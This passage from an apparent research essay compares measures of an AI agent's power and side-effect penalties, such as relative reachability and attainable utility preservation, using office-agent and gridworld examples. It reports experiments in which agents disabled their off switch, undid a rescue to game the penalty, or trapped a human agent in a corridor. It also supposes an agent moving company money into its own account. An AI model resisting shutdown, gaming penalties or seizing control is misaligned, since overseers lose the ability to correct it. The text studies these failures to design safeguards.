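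Carter sides with Davidson, which keeps the number of acts manageable. He then divides space and time into a grid and weights each act by how much of the grid its foreseeable consequences occupy, counting any overlap between acts once. This is meant to deal with near copies without anyone judging what matters. By this measure, twenty-one brands of detergent offer little more freedom than seven, because washing clothes with one brand occupies much the same space and time as washing them with another.

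Cote replies that physical overlap is a poor guide to similarity. Eating at one pizzeria is much like eating at another on the opposite side of an Italian city, though the two options hardly overlap physically. Watching a film, grading essays and playing chess are different activities, but someone at a computer can do all three in the same chair, looking at the same screen. An AI agent is usually in a similar position to the person at the computer, since most of what it does begins with changes to data on a few machines. Carter would also count the effects of those changes, but that may not help, because a report printed and posted to ten thousand shareholders could easily fill more of the grid than a ruinous transfer between two accounts.

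### Whether grouping brings content back in

If all the new layouts count as one option, the agent that has them scores 5. If we again swap the names of one layout and the money transfer, the eleven remaining layouts still count as one option, but the transfer counts as another, so the score rises to 6. Relabelling changes the grouped count, so the count isn't content-blind.

Grouping states by structure alone, so that states with the same kinds of futures open to them count as one option, merges far too much in the office example. Every outcome there is a state the agent never leaves, so the plain report, the layouts and the transfer would all count as a single option. A richer model would separate the transfer from the layouts by including what the money can buy, but somebody would have to decide to include the purchases and leave out the different ways of reading a report.

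Cote accepts that deciding how finely to describe options based on what seems relevant involves value judgments, but he thinks critics shouldn't overstate this problem. He argues that the rules economists study don't require any particular description, and that anyone who prefers a neutral one can use Carter's grid. This defends the rules but doesn't help someone who needs to score an actual agent, because neutral descriptions count reports that differ by a pixel as different options, or treat a film and a stack of essays as nearly the same.

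Grouping similar options requires much less judgement than deciding how good or bad each one is. People who disagree about whether the agent should ever move money can agree that twelve layouts of a report are much the same. But similarity still depends on who is judging. If one layout put the quarter's losses in a footnote, the office manager might still group it with the others, but a shareholder wouldn't.

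And a grouping that everyone accepted would bring the two updates level without putting the transfer ahead, since each would add one option.

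## Keeping options open and gaining dangerous ones

Grouping the layouts gives the two updates equal scores, but the money transfer is worse because of what it can do to everyone else. Counting, empowerment and POWER all leave this out because they score only what the agent itself can do. To capture it, we have to ask whose options change, and whether they grow or shrink.

Both updates give the agent more options, and neither changes anyone else's options on the day the developer installs it. When the agent acts, only the transfer reduces people's options, from 8 to 2.

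Researchers don't seem to have settled names for these two kinds of gain, so this section uses working definitions. An *option-preserving gain* adds to one agent's options without reducing the options of others, whichever option the agent uses. A *dangerous option expansion* gives an agent an option whose use would sharply and lastingly reduce what others can do.

Many gains neither keep options open nor add dangerous ones. An agent that gains the ability to book the only meeting room can keep colleagues out for an hour, but that loss is neither sharp nor lasting. Someone has to decide how severe a loss must be for the option to count as dangerous. A dangerous option may still be worth having, since every company lets someone move its money. An option is called dangerous because of what it could do to others, regardless of how likely the agent is to use it.

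An agent can keep its own options open while closing everyone else's. Turner's dissertation calls the behaviour of his experimental agents "option-preserving", but the term refers to the agent's own options, which are easy to confuse with other people's. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent maximising utility would increase its own future options and reduce those of its competitors.

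### Penalising lost options

The question of direction came up in research on *side effects*, the damage an agent does because its reward function doesn't mention the thing it damages. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to cross a room quickly. A vase stands in the shortest path, and nobody has told the agent to care about vases. Nobody could list everything it shouldn't break, so they subtract a general penalty from its reward:

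$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent has reached, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the *baseline*, the state we compare it with. The function $d$ measures the deviation from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that deviation is weighted. With a suitable $\beta$, the agent walks around the vase, because the detour takes only a moment. An agent whose task is to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because it can't get the reward otherwise.

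An obvious choice for $d$ is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But then every irreversible action gets the maximum penalty, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore look at every state the agent might want to reach. They define the *reachability* of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

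where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that the policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.9, a state that the agent can certainly reach in two steps has a reachability of 0.81, and a state it can never reach has 0. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, delay doesn't matter, and reachability is the agent's best chance of ever getting there. *Relative reachability* is the average loss across all states:

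$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big).$$

Because of the maximum with 0, gains in reachability don't lower the penalty. Suppose the world has ten states, and an action puts three of them out of reach for good but opens up two that the agent couldn't reach before. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the penalty is 3/10, and the two new states don't reduce it.

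A penalty on falls in empowerment would let an agent make up for lost options by gaining others. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent destroyed a plate of sushi and put a vase in its place, its empowerment might stay the same and it would receive no penalty. Relative reachability still ignores what the states are, because it gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value reaching them, perhaps using human feedback, which would make the measure depend on what the states are.

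### Choosing the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the *starting state*, the agent is penalized when the person eats, because the sushi can't be brought back. Agents that used relative reachability with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, although they could have reached their goal just as quickly without touching it.

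The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt before it falls off the end. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

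*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for the rescue, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by breaking the vase afterwards. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided both faults in the tests by Krakovna and colleagues.

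Some effects take time, so both groups of researchers also simulate what follows if the agent does nothing after its action. But this can penalise an agent for correcting its own mistake. Suppose the office agent schedules a wrong payment for next week. It receives a penalty at once, but the payment is now part of what will happen by default, so the agent may receive a second penalty if it cancels the payment tomorrow. Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, describes the general problem as a tradeoff, because it is hard to penalise delayed effects without giving agents a reason to undo the good they have done.

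Doing nothing can also be a bad default. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing it would crash, so it isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but specifying it requires knowing that the agent is driving. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) says that the baseline should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, since its purpose is to leave out whatever the agent didn't cause. It doesn't say how to find the default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's proposal to judge an agent's performance against how well an agent would do if it always handed the decision to a human. In an office, that would be a better baseline than an idle agent, though it requires predicting what the human would do.

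### Penalising gains as well

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli start from the possibility that designers give an agent the wrong goal and correct it later. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the right goal, whatever that turns out to be. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary goals that need not include the right one. For each auxiliary goal $i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action $a$ now, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. Then

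$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The auxiliary goals can be random, and in the experiments as few as five random goals were enough to make an agent cautious.

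Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it applies when an agent becomes more able to achieve the auxiliary goals as well as when it becomes less able. Turner and colleagues justify penalizing gains, even though nobody minds an agent getting better at the right goal, with the case of an agent that people are about to switch off. If the agent does nothing, it will soon be off and achieve nothing, whereas disabling the switch would let it achieve far more. Disabling the switch is purely a gain compared with the baseline of doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone gives the agent no reason to leave the switch as it is.

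### Leaving the off switch alone

They tested this in five gridworlds. The agent should avoid one side effect in each: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the off-switch world, the agent can't reach its goal before shutdown, so the best result is that it lets itself be switched off.

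| | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | failed | failed | failed | passed | passed |
| Relative reachability | passed | passed | failed | failed | passed |
| AUP, losses only | passed | passed | failed | passed | passed |
| AUP, one-step comparison | passed | passed | failed | passed | passed |
| Full AUP | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed |

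When AUP penalised only losses, it failed only the test in which the agent could avoid shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the inaction baseline: under both relative reachability and attainable utility, agents disabled the off switch when only losses were penalised, but did not when all changes were. Whether gains are penalised therefore seems to explain the result better than whether the penalty is based on reachable states or auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains.

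But the pattern depends on how the designers model shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues report that it didn't hold in another gridworld, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. They also warn that penalising gains can stop an agent from making changes that people want.

Penalising gains wasn't enough either. The fourth agent in the table had no model for simulating the future, so it compared acting now with waiting one step. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns 1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.996, as in most of the experiments. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Waiting is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. So the penalty is only 1, although staying on instead of shutting down is worth about 250. Full AUP avoids this mistake by simulating several steps of inaction, after which the agent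 is off.

These experiments are now old, and the researchers designed the boards to expose particular faults. Krakovna and colleagues called theirs a proof of concept. Their exact method compares every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld.

### The office agent under both penalties

Suppose the office agent can install the updates itself, and doing nothing leaves it with its four original tasks. Neither update takes away anything it could do before, so a penalty on losses is 0 for both. If the penalty applies to all changes and goals are drawn evenly, the average penalty for a very patient agent equals the rise in its POWER, because extra options never make a goal harder to achieve. That is 0.14 for the layouts and 0.03 for the transfer, so the penalty is about four times as large for the harmless update.

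Now suppose a developer has installed the transfer option and the agent uses it. All the outcomes in the example are permanent, so any action rules out all the others. Relative reachability therefore penalizes moving the money as much as booking a room, and on average AUP does too.

The problem is worse in a more realistic case. Suppose the agent can move the company's money into an account that only the agent controls, and can move it back at any time. Relative reachability without discounting gives no penalty, because the agent can still reach every state. AUP gives a very small one, because if the agent had waited, it could have made the transfer one step later and still obtained everything the money can buy. Meanwhile, people have only 2 options until the agent chooses to return the money. The penalties would count any damage the agent couldn't repair, such as staff leaving because nobody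 paid them, but not people's earlier loss of control.

Heitzig and Potham criticize both penalties for measuring what an agent's actions foreclose from the agent's perspective, rather than what humans can do. The agent's abilities are a reasonable stand-in for ours when both depend on the same things. For example, if a factory robot breaks a machine, neither the robot nor the staff can use it. But the agent's abilities are a poor stand-in when it takes something from us and keeps it.

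### From the agent's options to other people's

Turner reports in his dissertation that AUP also works in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, without reducing performance on the task. But *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) remarks that AUP and the future-tasks method protect "the agent's own options". Several researchers have tried to protect people's options instead.

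*Be Considerate* (2021) adjusts an agent's reward for its effect on the welfare and continued agency of others. The agent uses a probability distribution over what might matter to them, so it doesn't have to know who they are or what they want. A "caring" coefficient sets how much the effect on others counts relative to the agent's own reward. A follow-up, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), uses the example of a robot chef that has to leave a shared kitchen usable for the students who come after it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues compare a bystander's empowerment under a trained assistant and under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

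People can also lose options through advice. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) simulates an AI adviser that nudges a person towards the choice it expects them to value most. The nudges also raise the value of that choice, and the alternatives gradually drop out. The bias was smaller when the adviser also took long-term effects into account. The paper suggests requiring AI systems to compute people's future agency and penalise choices that reduce it.

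Researchers still disagree about whether to penalise gains. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) went back to penalising only losses, with the stepwise inaction baseline. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the absolute value, which penalises gains too, but ranks it fourth of five objectives, below deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth. This seems to protect the switch more dependably than relying on a general penalty, but it works because the designer has specified that this option matters. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the same penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers.

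For agents that use software tools, current practice is simpler. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the Model Context Protocol, a widely used interface that lets providers label a tool as read-only or destructive, and separate software that blocks hard-to-reverse actions. The labels are only advisory, and an agent may still cause trouble with a tool that is normally harmless. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that puts unrequested items in a shopping cart. Nobody can list all such side effects beforehand, so the paper recommends a separate check of what the agent did. The same difficulty led Krakovna and colleagues to look for a general penalty.

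### Measuring what other people could lose

A simple test follows from the two definitions. For each new action, we ask how far its use could shrink other people's options. Let $O$ be the options people have if the agent does nothing, and let $O_a$ be the options they have after it takes action $a$. The loss in bits is

$$\text{loss}(a) = \log_2 |O| - \log_2 |O \cap O_a|.$$

The intersection $O \cap O_a$ contains the original options that remain available. The logarithm agrees with Heitzig and Potham's measure, in which a person who can attain any one of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. An update gets the score of its most harmful new action.

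| | Penalty on the agent's losses | Penalty on all changes | Other people's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining the 12 layouts | 0 | 0.14 | 3 − 3 = 0 bits |
| Gaining the money transfer | 0 | 0.03 | 3 − 1 = 2 bits |

This finally puts the transfer ahead, without anyone having to judge that money matters more than margins. If we swapped the names of the transfer and a layout but kept their effects the same, the action that leaves people with 2 options would still score 2 bits.

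Counting only the original options that remain deals with the case of the sushi and the vase. If the company responded to losing its money by offering six kinds of complaint form, people would have 8 options again, but the score would still be 2 bits. With several people, we should calculate each person's loss separately, because someone could lose nearly everything without it showing in the total.

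Some dangerous gains come from combining actions that are each harmless alone, as with the earlier agent that can both submit and approve invoices. The test therefore has to cover courses of action that include at least one new action, and there may be far too many to check. An agent can also do damage gradually. If it removes people's options one at a time, the step from 8 to 7 is a loss of only 0.19 bits, but the total loss reaches 2 bits by the time 2 options are left. Keeping a running total would therefore reveal damage that a limit on single actions might miss.

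The test also inherits the problem of deciding when two options count as different. Suppose people can also save a file under any of 1,000 names, both before and after the transfer. Their options then fall from 1,008 to 1,002, a loss of only 0.009 bits unless somebody groups the file names together.

An unused option can have an effect too. Staff who know that the agent can empty the company's account may hesitate to switch it off. They have as many options as before, but switching off the agent has become much riskier.

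### Harm that removes no options

Some harmful actions leave everyone's options intact. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents for unintended damage. In some of its cases, an agent deletes unrelated files, which would count as a loss under the test above. In others, an agent needlessly lets every user of a computer change a file. This gives other users a new option without taking any away, and it causes harm only if somebody abuses that option.

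*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) counts exposing sensitive information as a serious harm even when the agent does it by accident. If the office agent emailed the staff's medical records to the whole company, people could still do all 8 things they could do before. The leak would score as a loss if we added keeping one's diagnosis private to the list, but we would add it because we already knew that privacy matters.

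The test can also be wrong in the other direction, because protecting people sometimes means taking options away. A spending limit that prevents fraud by removing one of the 8 options lowers the measure by 0.19 bits, while the leak does not lower it unless privacy is on the list.

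## Capability gains and losses that the measures misjudge

A spending limit can lower people's scores even when it protects them, and scores for an agent's own power can be just as misleading. Some rise when nothing important has changed, and others stay the same while an agent becomes far more dangerous. Most of the cases below are made up, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. They show how the formulas behave, but not how often real agents end up in such situations.

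### Two layouts outscore the company's money

The table puts the office agent's earlier scores together and adds a new version of the agent in the last row.

| | Actions | Empowerment | POWER | Fewest options the agent can leave people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 | 8 |
| With 12 report layouts | 16 | 4 bits | 0.94 | 8 |
| With the money transfer | 5 | 2.32 bits | 0.83 | 2 |
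| With the money transfer instead of ordering supplies | 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 | 2 |

Two layouts, rather than twelve, would be enough to beat the transfer, with 6 actions, 2.58 bits and a POWER of 0.86. One layout would tie with it on all three measures. Even if the transfer emptied every bank account in the country, the agent would still have 5 actions and the same 2.32 bits, because in this example each formula depends only on how many lasting outcomes the agent can choose from. The transfer would score higher than the layouts only if somebody changed the model, for example by including what the money could buy or by grouping the layouts and splitting the transfer by amount.

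### A swap that moves no score

In the last row, a developer has replaced the agent's ability to order supplies with the money transfer. Before, the agent had to leave people all 8 of their options, and now it can leave them with only 2. Its count, empowerment and POWER are still the same as at the start. The descriptions of the old and new agents differ only in the name of one outcome, so a measure that ignores what the outcomes are must give both agents the same score.

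Tarsney begins with a stricter comparison that avoids this fault. On this comparison, one position confers at least as much power as another only if it offers every lottery the other offers. It doesn't rank the original office agent against the swapped version, since each can do something the other can't. It also doesn't rank the agent with the layouts against the agent with the transfer, though it places both above the original.

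This comparison often cannot rank two positions. Tarsney points out that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so one position will rarely include everything in another. He therefore allows relabelling, which lets him compare many more positions but makes the two versions of the office agent equal. For someone who has to approve the swap, "unranked" is a more useful result than "equal", because it is a reason to look at what changed. A list of the added and removed actions would show the swap immediately.

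### Getting better at an old option

An agent can also become more dangerous without gaining any new action. Suppose the office agent can submit money transfers but fills in the form so badly that the bank rejects 99 attempts in 100. The company then installs a better model, which succeeds 99 times in 100. The average number of options people have left after an attempted transfer falls from 7.94 to 2.06.

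The count is 5 before and after. Empowerment also stays at 2.32 bits if a rejected request counts as a separate outcome. Whether the transfer is completed or rejected, the outcome shows that the agent attempted one, so the action can always be identified, however often it fails. Even an agent whose transfers were always rejected would have 2.32 bits. Error messages raised some of the estimates by Song and colleagues, which may be a real case of this.

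POWER doesn't change either. When goals are drawn evenly, a random goal is as likely to favour a rejection as a completed transfer, so an agent that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has the same POWER, 0.83, as one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Here the relabelling problem recurs and hides a change in skill.

The scores do rise if a failure leaves the agent with an outcome it could have chosen anyway. Suppose that after a rejection the agent sends the weekly report instead, and the rejection leaves no trace. The better model then raises empowerment from 2.00 to 2.31 bits and POWER from 0.80 to 0.83. Tarsney's stricter comparison also ranks the improved agent higher here, because it can bring about the same outcome with greater probability. Whether a 99-fold improvement shows up in the scores therefore depends on how failures are recorded.

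Finding an option is a separate skill from carrying it out. The corrected POWER of Turner and colleagues rises as the agent learns, and the effective empowerment that Yang and colleagues use is higher for agents with greater mastery of their environment. Computing POWER with and without the correction may help, since the gap is roughly what a better model would add. But for an office agent that hasn't discovered the transfer, the gap is only 0.03, which is very small for control of the company's money.

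### Harmless steps that form a harmful sequence

Suppose a finance agent gets permission to edit a supplier's bank details and permission to pay an approved invoice. Each permission is routine, but if the agent edits the details before paying, it can send the money to any account. This example is also constructed, and to keep it small, the agent can use each permission once, or wait.

After one step, either nothing has happened, the details have changed, or the invoice is paid. These three possible states give an empowerment of 1.58 bits, and they don't include the one in which the money has gone to the wrong account. After two steps there are five possible states, because the order of the two actions matters, and empowerment is 2.32 bits. POWER also rises with the discount factor, from 0.75 for an agent that cares only about the next step to 0.83 for a very patient one.

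A longer horizon is necessary here because a one-step score leaves out the misdirected payment, the only state worth worrying about. But a longer horizon isn't enough. Suppose another agent may choose a new template for office notices and may print one notice. The notice uses the old template if the agent prints first and the new one if it chooses the template first. This agent also has three possible states after one step and five after two, so its scores are the same as the first agent's. A two-step score includes the misdirected payment but gives it the same weight as a notice in a new template.

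A longer horizon also doesn't help if the harm happens along the way and leaves the final state unchanged. An agent that cuts off the company's phones all afternoon and restores them by evening ends the day in the same state as an idle agent. Turner and colleagues illustrate how much the final state can leave out with two small environments. The agent's empowerment is the same in both at every horizon, but only one lets it choose an intermediate state and a later state independently. POWER distinguishes the two environments because it counts rewards along the whole path.

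### Fences, refusals and other restrictions

If the company takes away the agent's ability to transfer money again, all three of the agent's scores fall back to where they started. The lower scores correctly describe what the agent can do, but they are misleading if somebody takes them to mean the agent is worse, as a developer who trained agents to raise their own empowerment would.

The scores also depend on how the company stops the transfers. Deleting the tool lowers all three scores. If the tool stays but every request returns an error message, the argument about rejections applies, and the scores may not change. If the company instead trains the model to refuse, the action is still open to the agent, so its count and its maximum empowerment stay the same, but an estimate of effective empowerment from its behaviour leaves out the transfer because the agent never makes one. All three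 methods keep people equally safe while the restriction holds, but if a clever user could talk the model out of refusing, the higher score is more reliable.

Empowerment and POWER can count a restriction on people, such as a fence, as a gain only if the model includes people's mistakes, which are the reason we put up fences. Without mistakes, an extra option can never lower a person's maximum empowerment, because the formula can give that option a probability of zero, and it can never lower POWER, because the best policy can ignore it. Removing an option can therefore never raise either measure.

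Suppose a child at the top of a staircase can play with any of three toys or go over the edge, which ends in hospital. Without a fence, every game carries a 10 per cent risk of a fall. The fence removes that risk, along with the option of going over deliberately. If we treat the toys and the hospital as lasting outcomes, the numbers are

| | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Without the fence | 1.63 bits | 0.9 × 4/5 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.77 |
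| With the fence | 1.58 bits | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Both scores fall when the parents put up the fence. The fence would raise POWER only if the risk of a fall were greater than 1 in 6, and empowerment only if it were greater than about 12 per cent. Most parents would put up a fence at a lower risk. The thresholds are so high because the hospital counts as a place where the child might want to be, just as each toy does.

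A defender of these measures could reply that the model leaves out most of the child's life. Injuries and addictions destroy far more options than fences and drug laws do, so a measure with a long enough horizon would count the restrictions as gains. The arithmetic largely supports this reply. If the child could settle on any of 100 activities instead of three, the fence would raise POWER once the risk of a fall exceeded about 1 in 5,000. But the result then depends on an estimate of how often people slip and a list of what they could otherwise have done. In a small model, a restriction that prevents a rare accident will still count as a loss.

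Some losses of options are justified even without a later gain. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), a paper on training assistants to raise a person's empowerment, gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have far fewer holidays to choose from, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having children for that reason. They have given up options for something they wanted more, and a score that leaves out what they wanted can count their decision only as a loss.

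### Gaining influence by giving up options

People also give up options to gain power over someone else. The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, writes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 or else forfeit $5,000. Paying $17,000 for the house would now cost $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to the buyer, and the seller can see this. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale has to accept that price.

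Suppose the buyer could at first offer any whole number of thousands from 16 to 20. If we treat the bet as removing the four higher offers, the buyer becomes weaker by all three measures, going from 5 options to 1, from 2.32 bits to 0, and from a POWER of 0.83 to 0.50.

We could instead count the outcomes the buyer can bring about, given how the seller will respond. Tarsney takes this approach in an example about friends ordering a pizza. They are so deferential that any one of them could get any combination of toppings by asking, so each has absolute power. Suppose the house seller would have accepted no less than $19,000. Before the bet, the buyer could get the house at that price or no house. Now the buyer can get the house for $16,000 or no house. There are still two possible outcomes and none of the scores has changed, although the buyer is $3,000 better off.

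Schelling doesn't claim that the tactic always works. The seller has to know about the commitment, and if the seller has already made an opposite one, there is no sale. The seller could also offer the third party a little money to cancel the bet. So we can't read a falling score as a sign of growing influence. But the tactic is fairly common outside thought experiments. Union officials, for example, may stir up their members before wage talks to make themselves unable to accept a low offer. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls having the idea as a graduate student and then seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

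If we count the ability to commit as an option, the buyer was already powerful before the bet and used that power by making it. This doesn't correct a score computed after the bet, when the buyer's influence over the price is greatest. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives some support for counting the ability as an option. It studies games in which one player can commit to a strategy before the other responds, and shows that more power to commit never reduces what the first player can get. However, the benefit can arrive in sudden jumps, so a small gain in this ability may matter a great deal or not at all.

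AI systems can also reason about commitment. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested versions of the language models Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini in simulated nuclear crises. Gemini appealed most often to Schelling's idea that seeming unpredictable can be an advantage, but its erratic behaviour created distrust and worked less well than Claude's more calculated signals. An agent can also bind itself to benefit people. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI system with their objective to make binding commitments so that people can predict what it will do, which would make people's options more dependable while reducing its own.

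### Blocking a corridor

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extended POWER to two agents that share a maze. Agent H stands for a human and agent A for a powerful AI. H first learns the best policy for each of many random goals as if it were alone. Harris and simonsdsuo then freeze those policies and let A learn the best response to each, on the assumption that an AI system would learn much faster than a person. A's score is

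$$\text{POWER}_A(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_H,R_A}\left[V_A^{\pi_A}(s \mid \gamma,\pi_H) - R_A(s)\right],$$

where $\pi_H$ is H's frozen policy, $\pi_A$ is A's best response to it, and $s$ records where both agents are. H has a corresponding score, which measures how well its old policies work now that A is there.

The two agents' goals were statistically independent, but positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. For far-sighted agents (discount factor 0.99), the correlation between the two scores was −0.32. Harris and simonsdsuo then stopped the agents from occupying the same square, so that one could block the other, and the correlation fell to −0.45. Agent A's POWER was highest where it could trap agent H in a dead-end corridor, and H's POWER was low in those positions.

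For short-sighted agents (discount factor 0.1), the same rule had the opposite effect, moving the correlation from −0.54 to −0.45. Both agents lost POWER by standing next to each other, so both had reason to keep apart. Harris and simonsdsuo say that the value of blocking the corridor appeared quite abruptly somewhere above a discount factor of 0.9, though they didn't publish the data. If that is right, someone who scored the maze with too short a horizon would miss the blocking option.

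In the experiment, A's score reflects the option of blocking the corridor, and A hasn't yet given anything up, so this isn't a pure case of Schelling's tactic. We can extend it with a constructed case in which A binds itself to stand at the mouth of the corridor permanently. A can then be in only one place, which gives it 0 bits of empowerment over its own position. H can still move between two squares inside the corridor, which gives it 1 bit, compared with 4.9 bits if it could reach 30 squares. A therefore scores lower than H, even though A is confining H.

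The result also depends on how Harris and simonsdsuo drew the goals. They assigned each reward to a pair of positions, one for each agent, so almost any goal for A depends partly on where H is. An agent that didn't care where H was would have much less reason to hold it in place. The result comes from one maze with one unusual corridor, so it seems best to read it as proof that such a motive can arise from independent goals, not as evidence of how common it is.

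Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, distinguish an agent's *freedom*, which is its influence over its own outcomes, from its *power over others*, which is its influence over other people's outcomes. A score of A's own movements leaves out the second. They measure each by the set of outcomes that the agent's preferences can bring about, given everyone else's preferences. While A can still choose whether to guard the corridor, it has power over H by this definition, even if it doesn't mind where it stands. But once A has bound itself to stay, nothing it later wants affects H, so its power over H also drops to zero. Their theory covers only arrangements in which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, which excludes most bargaining. Still, the example suggests that counting A's effects on H isn't enough to capture a commitment that A has already made.

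### The chance that one option is dangerous

Many of these complaints fault the measures for not detecting harm, but their designers meant them to measure ability, and they can do that accurately. Song and colleagues recommend combining empowerment with measures of task success and explicit safety checks. A developer who did that could accept that sixteen actions are more than five and still refuse to install the transfer. This defence works well for the layouts, the swap and the deleted tool, but not for the agent whose transfers went from 1 per cent to 99 per cent success, or for the buyer who made the bet. In those cases, how much the agent could get done changed, while the scores either stayed the same or fell.

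Another defence, already mentioned for simple counting, is that a large number of options is a warning in itself. If each new option has an independent probability $p$ of being dangerous, the chance that at least one of $n$ is dangerous is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1 per cent, this gives the earlier figure of about 11 per cent for twelve options, and the figure passes 50 per cent at 69 options. Combinations make the argument stronger. Adding twelve actions to the original four creates 114 new pairs, whereas adding one creates four. If each new pair had a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful in combination, the larger update would have a 10.8 per cent chance of containing a harmful pair and the smaller one a 0.4 per cent chance.

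The formula assumes that new options are drawn at random, so it fails when somebody chooses them. Suppose developers review every layout, and the review catches 99 of every 100 dangerous options. An option that passes then has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, and the chance that any of the twelve is dangerous is about 0.12 per cent. A single action that skipped the review would still have a 1 per cent chance, about eight times the chance for the twelve layouts combined. The formula also assumes that the options are independent. If unreviewed layouts all use the same code, so that either all or none are dangerous, the chance for the whole update is 1 per cent however many layouts it adds.

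The measures are even less helpful when someone is looking for harmful options. If each randomly added option has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, it would take 230 additions to reach a 90 per cent chance that the agent had gained a dangerous one. A thief who wants the company's money needs to add only one option, the ability to transfer it.

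## Human options as the objective of an AI system

Designers can also give an AI system the goal of protecting or enlarging people's options. The system then doesn't need to guess what people want. In the more familiar approach, an assistant works out what people want and tries to bring it about, so if it guesses wrong, it pursues a goal nobody has.

### Help without guessing

Du and colleagues (2020) called this approach *assistance via empowerment*. Empowerment, the influence a person's actions can have on later states, takes a lot of computation to measure, so they used a substitute. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes the substitute as a measure of how much the final states vary when the person acts at random. In one test, people piloted a simulated lunar lander with help from a program designed both to land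 the craft and to keep the pilot's empowerment high. A moderate weight on empowerment made landing easier. With too much weight, the program tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft in the air can go to more places than one on the ground.

Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) used a simpler score, which Yang and colleagues describe as the number of choices open to the other agent. Franzmeyer's assistant opened doors for its leader and, if it planned far enough ahead, stepped aside so that the leader could walk down a tunnel to a reward. When it planned less far ahead, it stood in the way, because the leader would have fewer places to go inside the tunnel. Both assistants became obstacles when the other party had to give up some options to get something.

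### The power-hungry person

Jacob Cannell, who blogs about AI safety and runs a startup, defends a more ambitious version of the proposal. He argues that health, wealth and knowledge help with almost any long-term aim, so a system that maximises people's power will serve their long-term aims without learning what those aims are. He accepts that such a system would favour saving over spending, and suggests that it could learn people's values to serve their short-term aims.

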